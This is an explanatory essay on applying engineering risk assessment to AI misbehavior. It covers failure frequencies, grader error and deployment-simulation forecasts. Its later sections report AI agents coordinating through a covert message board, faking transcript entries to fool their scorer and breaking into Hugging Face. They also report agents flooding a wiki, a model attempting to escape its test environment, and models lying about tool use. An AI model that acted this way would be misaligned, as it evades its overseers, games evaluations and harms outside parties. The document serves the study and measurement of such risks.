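# Can quantitative risk assessment assign credible frequencies to AI misbehavior?

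## How safety engineers assign failure frequencies

Quantitative risk assessment means estimating in numbers how often a harmful event will happen and how much harm it will do. Chemical engineers use it to decide whether a vessel needs another safeguard, and nuclear regulators use it to rank the ways a reactor core can melt. The assessor breaks an accident into steps, puts a number on each step, combines the numbers and compares the result with a level of risk that a company or regulator will tolerate.

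The same approach might extend to AI misbehavior, which here means an AI system breaking limits stated by its developer or user, whether through error, misuse or the system's own aims. For example, a chatbot may deceive its user, or an agent may exceed its permissions and delete files while pursuing a task. It is less clear whether the resulting frequencies would be credible. Engineers took decades to learn which of their own frequencies to trust, and two inventors of their most popular method think its users still trust too many of the frequencies they assign.

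### Frequencies, probabilities and trees

A failure frequency is the expected number of failures per unit of time. A pump that stops about once in ten years has a frequency of 0.1 a year. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as an hour of operation for a pump, or a conversation turn or completed task for an AI system. A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 turns has the same failure rate whether it serves one office or a whole country, but its failure frequency rises with use. At a million turns a day, it misbehaves ten times a day on average.

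An accident begins with an initiating event, which causes harm if every safeguard then fails. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop the accident by itself, and its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it fails when needed. A PFD is a probability, not a rate per year, so a correct accident calculation contains exactly one frequency, that of the initiating event. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports that analysts often forget this and multiply two frequencies together, which gives an answer in "per year squared".

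Many safeguards fail without anyone noticing. If a valve fails this way at a rate λ and the plant tests it at intervals of T, it stays broken for half an interval on average before a test reveals the failure, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is roughly λT/2. A valve that fails once in 50 years and is tested yearly has a PFD of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. This formula works only for safeguards that are idle most of the time. When demands arrive more than twice as often as tests, Bridges and colleagues tell analysts to drop the initiating event and start from the safeguard's failure rate. That rule seems to apply to a filter that screens every output of an AI system.

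Engineers combine such numbers with two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works backward through its possible causes. If several things must all go wrong, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided they are independent. If any one of them is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate as long as they are small. Suppose cooling fails if two pumps both fail, each with probability 0.01, or if the power supply fails, with probability 0.001. The total is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011. Nearly all of it comes from the power supply, so adding a third pump would reduce it only slightly.

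An event tree instead works forward from an initiating event. It forks at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure, until each path reaches an outcome. The frequency of a path is the frequency of the initiating event times the probabilities along its branches, and a fault tree can supply each of those probabilities. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the general name for breaking accidents into linked events and computing how often the outcome occurs.

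Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a shortcut. It follows a single path through the event tree, the one on which every safeguard fails, and it uses round numbers. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), companies developed it in the 1990s as a streamlined tool with conservative rules and order-of-magnitude estimates. Before that, plants sometimes settled how many safeguards they needed by emotional appeal or by who argued loudest, as the method's first textbook, CCPS's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), recalls. (CCPS is the Center for Chemical Process Safety, a part of AIChE.)

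Take a chemical reactor whose pressure control fails about once in ten years. A relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 should open, and an operator who hears a high-pressure alarm should shut off the feed, with a PFD of 0.1. The vessel ruptures only if both fail:

0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ per year, or once in 10,000 years.

If the company tolerates a rupture no more than once in 100,000 years (10⁻⁵ a year), the design falls short by a factor of ten. Another layer with a PFD of 0.1 would close the gap, and so would better maintenance that cut control failures to one in a hundred years. Since every value is a power of ten, the analyst can add exponents (1 + 2 + 1 = 4, against a target of 5), and Bridges and colleagues see no reason to buy software for this.

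The missing layer would often be a safety instrumented function, in which a sensor, a logic unit and a valve shut the process down automatically. Engineers grade these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from the international standard IEC 61508. For a function that the plant rarely calls on, SIL 1 means a PFD between 0.1 and 0.01, and each further level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4 at between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. For functions in continuous use, the scale uses dangerous failures per hour instead. The reactor above needs a SIL 1 function. A higher nominal rating may add little protection, because the standard calculation covers only the instruments and leaves out human errors, such as a technician forgetting to remove a bypass or miscalibrating several sensors in the same way. Bridges and colleagues argue that a nominal SIL 3 function may prove to be only SIL 1 once analysts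 include those errors.

### Credit for safeguards, and how analysts abuse it

A plant may have many safeguards, but engineers include only some of them in the multiplication. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, says a safeguard must at least be effective, independent and auditable. It is effective if it can stop the particular accident being analyzed without help. It is independent if it shares nothing important with the initiating event or with any other safeguard that is counted. It is auditable if inspectors can confirm from tests and records that it works. A safeguard can qualify for one accident but not another.

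The calculation is most likely to fail when the layers are not independent. If the control system that failed in the example also drives the alarm, the operator gets no warning, so the second layer earns no credit and the rupture frequency goes back up to 10⁻³ a year. One of the originators has seen companies split a single shutdown system into two "layers" that share a logic unit, which lowers the calculated frequency without making the plant safer. The rules also forbid counting one work crew twice. When safeguards share causes of failure, LOPA does not apply and the analyst has to return to fault trees and event trees. Shared causes become an acute problem when one AI model supervises another.

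Most of the numbers come from tables. CCPS publishes typical values for initiating events and protection layers, and companies keep their own approved lists. Both draw on failure records from many plants, and the values change as people learn more. An example table in the 2001 textbook gave a relief valve a PFD of 0.001, but a CCPS committee later concluded from industry data that 0.01 was more accurate. The committee then looked at the manual block valves that many plants fit on either side of a relief valve, which disable it when closed. Studies at several companies had found that workers left these block valves closed 1 to 4 percent of the time, even with a seal and a tag to show that they were open. The committee therefore set the PFD of this arrangement at 0.1 until a site either shows by independent audit that its error rate is below 0.005 or installs something more reliable. That revision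 alone raises the rupture frequency in the reactor example tenfold.

This is also the first complaint that Bridges and colleagues make about how industry uses the method. Analysts pick a value from a list and never check that it applies to their own equipment. A relief valve in clean gas behaves quite differently from one in acid. Few sites have the records needed to check, partly because staff do not report near misses. There should be 20 to 100 near-miss reports for every actual loss, but the industry averages about two.

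The second complaint is about what they call cooking the numbers. When a calculated frequency comes out too high, an analyst can lower it by multiplying it by further probabilities, such as the chance that leaking gas ignites or that anyone is standing nearby. These probabilities have a poor record. In one incident, two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers had gathered around the fault to fix it, and an ordinary LOPA would have assumed fewer people were there. Bridges and colleagues advise against using such probabilities where a company cannot validate them. They also object that some companies now require LOPA for all accident scenarios, when its originators expected engineers to apply it to a few percent of them.

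Bridges and colleagues also say that each number in a LOPA is typically uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. The errors might cancel, but they probably go in the same direction, because the same managers look after all the equipment in a plant. If all three numbers in the reactor example were ten times too optimistic, the vessel would rupture once in ten years instead of once in 10,000. They conclude that a calculated frequency below 10⁻⁴ a year is "meaningless", which rules out the example's target of 10⁻⁵, an ordinary one. They would still use the method to compare safeguards, but would not trust its absolute figures. Much of their evidence comes from nuclear power, whose regulators had reached a similar position in 1979.

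### The Reactor Safety Study

American nuclear regulators had tried to estimate accident probabilities before, with little success. According to a 2016 history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), some experts in the 1950s refused to give its predecessor agency a number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that anyone could know it. In the 1960s a contractor estimated the frequency of a catastrophic accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. The agency did not publish the study that the estimate was meant for.

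In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, for a much larger attempt. Rasmussen's team spent three years building fault trees and event trees for two reactors, and the NRC released the result in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400. The press release described nuclear plants as about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Critics attacked the study's calculations, and a congressional committee chairman called its presentation misleading. The NRC appointed seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

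In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the team that calculated the probabilities had found no adequate way to quantify common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components. The reviewers added that nobody can prove an event tree complete, so there is always doubt about what such a calculation omits. They still judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever show with high confidence that core melts are much rarer than the upper limit implied by operating experience alone.

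In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and declared the study's estimate of overall risk unreliable, but it supported wider use of PRA. Its instructions allowed staff to use the probabilities to compare designs or rank accident sequences. Staff could use PRA to estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem fails only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or defend a conservative analysis.

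Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open, coolant drained out, and operators who misunderstood their instruments shut down pumps that the core needed. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had singled out small leaks and human error as major contributors to risk. The team had not identified this exact sequence and had studied a different make of reactor. Even so, Thomas Wellock, the agency's historian, writes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident saved the team's report.

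Experts still dispute whether the frequencies were accurate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an analysis from the electricity industry's research institute, estimated that WASH-1400 understated them by less than a factor of four, if at all, and more likely overstated them. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, called them "more or less right" some 40 years later. Bridges and colleagues disagree sharply. They count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years worldwide, or roughly one per thousand reactor-years, against a licensing prediction that they put at one per million. Much of that thousandfold gap depends on the choice of prediction. The same record exceeds the NRC's benchmark for core damage, 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, by a factor of only six to nine. The count also pools Chernobyl with reactors of very different design, and it includes three meltdowns that,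 they say, nobody has made public, so readers cannot check them. Informed people can still argue for an error of under tenfold, which would be respectable for this kind of work, or for a thousandfold error, which would not.

The ranking of dangers has held up better. WASH-1400 drew attention to the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, and in 1988 the NRC issued a rule on it. The study also put its assumptions on paper, so critics could dispute a particular failure rate instead of a general assurance. A second large study in 1990, with 15 more years of data, produced similar results and estimated that plants were somewhat safer. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed, to supplement its older engineering rules.

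### Random failures and design failures

These methods were developed for hardware such as pumps and valves, which wear out or corrode at rates manufacturers can measure. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that fault trees and similar techniques are unsuitable for AI because software does not wear out. Software fails systematically, meaning that a design fault produces the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur, and only a design change removes it. Measuring the failure rate does not identify the fault. Techniques that add up component failures also miss behavior that emerges only from the whole system. Khlaaf sees a further difficulty with general-purpose models, because nobody has specified the conditions under which they should work and the range of possible uses is too large to assess.

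Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a related criticism of AI developers who base their case for safety on tests done at release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test aircraft did not crash.

Safety standards make much the same distinction. The numerical targets in IEC 61508 apply to random failures. For software, the standard prescribes development practices instead. It treats AI as a means of correcting faults and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2 and above.

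Software engineers have argued for half a century about whether it makes sense to speak of software reliability. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a mailing-list thread among safety specialists, Bishop quotes a blunt argument from the consultant Nick Tudor that it does not, because the same inputs always give the same output and only the environment is random. Littlewood, who has published on the subject since 1973, agrees that the same inputs always give the same output. He still thinks it makes sense to speak of reliability, because nobody knows when a program will next receive an input that makes it fail, so its failures occur at random.

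The argument is easy to write down. Suppose that a program fails on a fixed set of inputs, F, and let Q(x) be the chance that the next input is x. The probability that the next use fails is then

p = the sum of Q(x) over every x in F.

The program's design determines F, so F is not random. Q depends on how people use the program. A navigation program that fails on every route across the international date line has a p of 10⁻⁴ if one request in 10,000 crosses the line, but for a shipping company in Fiji the same program might fail every day. If Q stays constant and each use is independent of the last, an assessor can treat successive uses as draws from an urn and apply ordinary statistics. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* traces this approach back over forty years and notes its success with the protection software of British nuclear plants.

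Everything then depends on Q. Another contributor to the *Software reliability* thread objects that testers work with a sample of inputs and may be unable to show that it resembles what users will send. The program could encounter failing inputs outside the sample more often than failing inputs within it.

In one respect, AI systems fit the theory better than older software does. Many language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable answer one time and a bad one the next, and Tudor's premise no longer holds. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, treat machine learning as statistical modeling and would allocate part of a system's allowed rate of random dangerous failures to the AI's wrong outputs. They require representative training data and similar operating environments for every copy. Their worked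 example, a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement, is much simpler than a chatbot.

They also consider relying on a record of successful use. They estimate that this would take 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, or about 340 and 34,000 years for a single machine, and they think such records are hard to accumulate. A popular AI service accumulates hours faster than a train does. With 100,000 copies running at once, it would pass 300 million hours in about four months, if no copy failed, nobody changed the model and users kept making the same sorts of requests.

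Littlewood seems right that a program in use has a failure rate even when all its faults are design faults. But the rate depends on both the program and how it is used, and it can change when either changes or when an attacker deliberately chooses the inputs. Khlaaf is also right that knowing the rate doesn't reveal where the fault is.

### Four tests of a credible frequency

The engineers' experience suggests four tests for any frequency that someone proposes for AI misbehavior.

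1. The assessor has defined the event and the exposure. "The model deceives users one time in 100,000" means little until it is clear what counts as deception and whether the 100,000 are turns, conversations or days.
2. The data come from relevant conditions. A failure rate from clean gas service is no guide to a valve in acid, and a rate from one mix of prompts may be no guide to another.
3. The estimate carries a stated uncertainty, wide enough to include causes that several safeguards share. The Lewis group could forgive WASH-1400 its rough numbers much more easily than its narrow error bounds.
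4. Somebody can check the prediction. A forecast of ten failures in next month's million turns can turn out wrong by the end of the month. No one will ever observe enough reactors to test a frequency of 10⁻¹⁶ a year.

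## Defining the failure and counting its occurrences

Calculator hacking is a minor deception in which a chatbot uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did this 35.2 times per 100,000 turns in ChatGPT conversations. This rate has a clear event and a clear measure of exposure, the number of turns, which most claims about AI misbehavior lack. Even so, assessors can get very different rates for the same behavior, depending on what they count as a failure and what they divide by.

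### Choosing the exposure

For a service that handles a million turns a day, an assumed round number, this rate of calculator hacking gives a yearly frequency of

35.2 / 100,000 × 1,000,000 × 365 ≈ 128,000 cases a year.

At 100 million turns a day it would be 12.8 million. But the rate applies only to the kind of traffic the team sampled. The sample left out business accounts, software that calls the model directly and conversations with file attachments, among other things. An assessor who multiplies the rate by all of a company's turns assumes that the model behaves the same way in the traffic the team didn't sample.

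Turns are also easy to confuse with conversations. The team drew turns at random and graded one response for each, so the two units look alike in the sample. OpenAI gives the sample size in conversations (roughly 200,000 or more per model) but the smallest rate it can expect to measure in messages (1 in 200,000). In use, a conversation may run to ten turns, and up to 0.35 percent of such conversations would then contain calculator hacking, or fewer if some contain several cases.

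The choice of unit for a failure rate matters more for agents, which may take hundreds of actions on one task. Suppose an agent breaks a limit once in 100,000 actions and takes 200 actions an hour, which is one failure per 500 agent-hours. The chance of a failure is then about 0.1 percent for a half-hour task and 13 percent for a task that runs for three days. A thousand copies running all year would produce about 17,500 failures. If customers start assigning longer tasks, the rate per task rises even if the rate per action stays the same.

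This arithmetic assumes that the risk per action stays constant, but it may not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. In limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access. An agent that has been stuck for six hours may be more likely to try something forbidden than one that has just started. If so, an hourly rate from short tests would be too low for long tasks. It seems safest to report agents' failures both per task and per hour, along with the length of the tasks.

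### Choosing the event

Most calculator hacking probably does no damage. If one case in 10,000 leads somebody into a harmful mistake, the million-turn service has 128,000 deceptions a year and about 13 harmful ones. Both figures are legitimate, but they have different uses. In the engineers' calculation, an agent's attempt to leave its test environment is an initiating event, even if a firewall stops it. An assessor therefore has to count attempts to measure the firewall's effect, and count harmful cases to check the final answer against experience.

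An analyst can count events other than attempts and harm, as a case from July 2026 shows. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks AI agents to exploit known flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another. Many were accidentally given impossible tasks. They discovered that they could leave messages in the folder names of a shared server for software packages, and they worked together to look for ways to fool the program they thought would score them. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues about the scoring.

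The share of agents counted as tampering depends on the definition. Two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a colleague from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), at least 20 percent of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50 percent. About 7 percent faked some entries, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found no agent that had used such fakes on a large scale to get a passing score.

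### One break-in or 700?

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The 700 can be set against several totals:

| Agents that joined the attack, as a share of | Size of the group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the board at least four hours before the attack began | 533 | over 90% |
| All agents that used the board | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| All agents launched | tens of thousands | roughly 1% to 4% |

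The first row describes what agents did after they had found a group of peers with a plan, while the last also includes thousands of agents that never saw the board. Someone could therefore quote the first row to show that the models are dangerous, or the last to reassure, without lying in either case.

The figure of 700 also depends on what the investigators counted. They had an AI model search the transcripts for agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as looking online for exposed passwords. An agent that only searched for a password therefore counts the same as one that ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

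OpenAI's technical report treats all this as one incident. For estimating how often such break-ins start, one is a better count than 700 because the agents did not decide independently. One agent found working credentials and posted them, and later found a way to make Hugging Face's server return files. After another agent reproduced the method, participation rose from about 20 percent of the agents on the board to over 90 percent. Counting these as 700 separate failures would make the estimate look far more certain than it is, and the same problem affects test runs that share a cause.

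But a count of one leaves out the attack's scale and history. Agents had been passing notes through the same server since May. In late June some gained administrator access, and in early July their traffic knocked the server offline. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy on July 6 and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. This quick return suggests that outbreaks were close to routine under those conditions, although the new board was hardly an independent repeat, since OpenAI had trained the main model while the earlier boards existed.

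A sensible record would include both the frequency of outbreaks and the number of agents in each. Multiplying the yearly frequency by the average number of agents per outbreak gives the expected number of misbehaving agents per year. A company that runs one agent at a time mainly needs the frequency, but for a company that runs 10,000 together, the number of agents per outbreak matters at least as much.

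### Why incident counts are not frequencies

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a process for disclosing cases in which models act against their developers' intentions, and it came with six reports from the previous six months. The six reports count only what OpenAI had found and chosen to publish, so they do not establish a rate of twelve incidents a year. Readers also cannot tell from them whether the models had become safer, because the number of agent runs could have doubled or fallen by half in those six months.

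Detection is uneven too. According to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), OpenAI discovered all six cases during training or evaluation, and those are the places where it looks hardest. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that a month later the company disclosed four more, including two it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened. In the Hugging Face case, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 about agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the alert to ExploitGym and the message board, and the person on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. An incident log from the end of June might have contained nothing worth publishing. OpenAI noticed the July break-in on July 19, six days after it ended.

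Counts also rise when people report more. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. If it works, the number of known incidents will go up even if the models stay the same. Chemical plants have the same problem. Most of their near misses go unreported, so a plant that fixed its reporting would appear to become far more dangerous.

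Incident counts also depend on what developers disclose. In early September, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not made the episode public (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). As with Hugging Face, it is unclear whether to count this as one failure or 17,000. An analyst quoted by ABC News called OpenAI's new disclosure process a step in the right direction but noted that it remains internal and voluntary.

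A much larger number appeared later that month in *Scoop*, an Axios article. Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total includes tests and real use, and both failed and successful attempts. In some tests, the companies were deliberately trying to provoke misbehavior. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm.

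Mills also gives a rough denominator, reporting that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Dividing the number of episodes by the number of runs gives anything from about 2 percent (20,000 out of 900,000) to 45 percent (90,000 out of 200,000). Even that wide range is unreliable, because some of the episodes happened outside tests and should not be counted. The same article includes a far more useful figure. In one set of experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs. This is a proper failure rate, but it comes from tasks that the model could not solve without escaping, so it doesn't show how often users would put the model in that situation.

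Incident reports are still useful because they show that a kind of failure can happen, and a verified count sets a minimum number of occurrences. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. To support a frequency estimate, such a log would also have to record how many agents ran, for how long, on what kinds of tasks, and how closely people monitored them.

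### When the grader is wrong

Random sampling solves the denominator problem, since the assessor knows how many outputs are in the sample. A grader, usually an AI model but sometimes a person, then labels each output as misbehavior or not. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade outputs for 20 categories of failure.

When failures are rare, even an accurate grader can greatly overstate their rate. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs it passes. If the true rate is 10 failures per 100,000 outputs, a grader with 90 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity would flag 9 of the 10 real failures in 100,000 outputs. It would also flag 0.1 percent of the 99,990 acceptable outputs, or about 100. The measured rate would be 109 per 100,000, nearly eleven times the true rate, and only about one flag in twelve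 would mark a real failure.

If p is the true rate and q the reported one, then

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives the correction that epidemiologists use for screening tests:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the numbers above, p = (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000, as it should be.

This works only if the assessor knows the specificity almost perfectly. Suppose it is really 99.89 percent, one hundredth of a percentage point lower than assumed. The same 109 flags now give p = (0.00109 + 0.9989 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9989 − 1), which is about −1 per 100,000. The true rate cannot be negative. The estimate is negative because false alarms alone would be expected to produce about 110 flags, so the data offer no evidence of any real failures.

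Errors in sensitivity are less dangerous at this level. If the grader catches 45 percent of failures instead of the assumed 90, the true rate is twice the estimate, which is a modest error by the standards of quantitative risk assessment. For common failures, neither kind of error is severe. At a true rate of 10 percent, the same error in specificity changes the estimate by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

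The example probably understates the specificity of OpenAI's graders. False alarms cannot outnumber flags, so a low flag rate is evidence of high specificity. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4's responses before release, their grader flagged calculator hacking in only 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, which implies a specificity of at least 99.998 percent on those conversations. Most of the 35.2 flags per 100,000 turns in real use are therefore likely to be genuine, unless something about live conversations causes more false alarms.

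Validating a specificity directly is hard. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 100 per 100,000 to within 2 per 100,000 would require people to check about ten million acceptable outputs. Checking only the flags takes much less work. In the example, a million turns would produce about 1,090 flags, of which about 90 are real, and a small team can read 1,090 transcripts. The reviewers can then exclude the false alarms from the estimate, as long as they can recognize them.

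The grader would also miss about 10 failures among the 999,000 outputs it did not flag, so reading 10,000 of those at random would most likely turn up none. An assessor can plant known failures and see how many the grader catches, although planted cases may be easier to spot than natural ones. The assessor can also estimate the total number of failures by adding a second grader that works differently. If the first grader finds 90 confirmed failures, the second finds 80, and 72 are on both lists, then the first has caught 72 of the second's 80, or 90 percent, and the total is probably about 100. If both graders overlook the same subtle cases, this estimate will be too low.

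A low rate would be believable if people had confirmed the flags, and if the developer had measured the grader's sensitivity to that particular failure on realistic cases and done so again for each new model. Successful forecasts can't replace these checks. Williams and colleagues test their forecasting fairly by running the same grader on real conversations after release, but a grader that missed nine in ten failures both before and after release could still make the forecasts look excellent.

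False alarms matter less when the assessor compares models by subtracting one reported rate from another, because they nearly cancel if the error rates stay the same. Ratios of reported rates are still misleading. If the true rate in the example doubled to 20 per 100,000, the reported rate would rise only 8 percent, from 109 to 118.

METR ran into most of these problems in the Hugging Face investigation. Its AI classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 96 transcripts with faked entries but missed several others, including one from the agent that had started the message board. An earlier search for deception had not detected the technique. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. The investigators saw no sign that the classifier had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

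### If written reasoning stops showing intent

Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and graders can read it. To assess misaligned actions, such as deceiving a user about a tool, Williams and colleagues gave the grader the model's full written reasoning. They warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip key steps or learn to obscure their intent.

They have only weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost when graders can't see the model's reasoning. On a public collection of conversations, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.5 when graders could see the reasoning and 3.1 when they could not, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers expect the effect to vary between kinds of failure. A grader can recognize calculator hacking from the record of what the model did with its browser, but when a model wrongly tells a user that all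 the tests passed, the grader may not be able to tell from the words alone whether the model lied or made a mistake.

The frequency of misbehavior, as defined here, can still be partly estimated despite this loss, because a false statement about tests breaks the user's limits whatever the reason for it. The share due to deliberate deception would be much harder to estimate, as would the number of agents that considered a forbidden act without carrying it out. In the Hugging Face transcripts, agents explained at length that they wanted to fool the scorer. Without those explanations, the investigators would have had to work from actions alone, in records that some of the agents had altered.

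A drop in a grader's sensitivity might also be mistaken for progress. If sensitivity fell from 90 to 45 percent because a new model's reasoning was harder to read, and the developer still corrected its counts with the old figure, it would estimate a true rate of 10 per 100,000 as 5 per 100,000.

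## Forecasting common failures from real conversations

A developer that counts failures in live use learns how often they occur only after users have encountered them, so it needs a forecast to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's researchers forecast failure rates by deployment simulation, in which they replay real past conversations with an unreleased model and count how often it misbehaves. They compared their forecasts with what happened after release and published both the accurate and the inaccurate ones.

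### How the replay works

Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, delete everything after each one, and have the new model write the next reply. If someone asked GPT-5.2 for a cake recipe and then asked how to make it without eggs, GPT-5.4 would receive the whole exchange, including GPT-5.2's recipe, and answer only the question about eggs.

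Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking. The team adds anything important to its list of categories and freezes the grader's instructions for each category. The share of replies that the grader flags in a category becomes the forecast for that category. After release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the observed rate with the forecast.

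Ordinary safety tests can't directly forecast how common a failure will be, because their designers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. Replayed conversations also include routine requests, in their usual proportions, and models seldom classify them as tests. The main simplification is that the replay stops after one reply, so it leaves out how users respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

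The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. With GPT-5 as the starting point, the researchers made forecasts for the three later releases in 20 categories, for a total of 60. Eleven categories concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concern deception or evasion, such as inventing the results of a tool. The researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in hindsight, but they fixed the 20 for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, so those deserve the most weight.

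### Getting the size and direction right

Across the 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 turns, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. This is very good by the standards of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), in which engineers work with numbers that may be wrong by a factor of ten.

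The correlation is less impressive than it looks, however. Some failures are a hundred times as common as others and remain so from one model to the next, so repeating the previous model's rates would also give a high correlation. In the published rates for 20 categories, the correlation with GPT-5.4's actual rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's actual rates.

Predicting whether a failure will become more or less common is harder. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's existing tests, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods produced results for nine categories of harmful content over the three releases, or 27 cases in all. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the existing test 7 times. Across all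 27 cases, including those with hardly any change, the simulation was right 20 times and the existing test 16 times.

Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were ties in the extremism category. The prompts had drawn no extremist content from any of the models, so they could not predict a direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller lead, and on very few cases. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the actual rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

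### Against the previous model's rates

The simplest possible forecast is that nothing will change. It costs nothing, and it turned out to be hard to beat. The following rates per 100,000 turns are for 7 of the 20 categories:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
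| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on lying about tools, a common form of deception. Its rate tripled, and the simulation forecast the new rate to within 5 percent. The method did worst on calculator hacking, which it forecast would become about six times rarer than in GPT-5.2. The behavior instead became about three times more common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

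To compare the two approaches formally, the team gave each forecast a score. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N real replies, then

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score is better because it means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, meaning that if neither approach were better, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two times in three.

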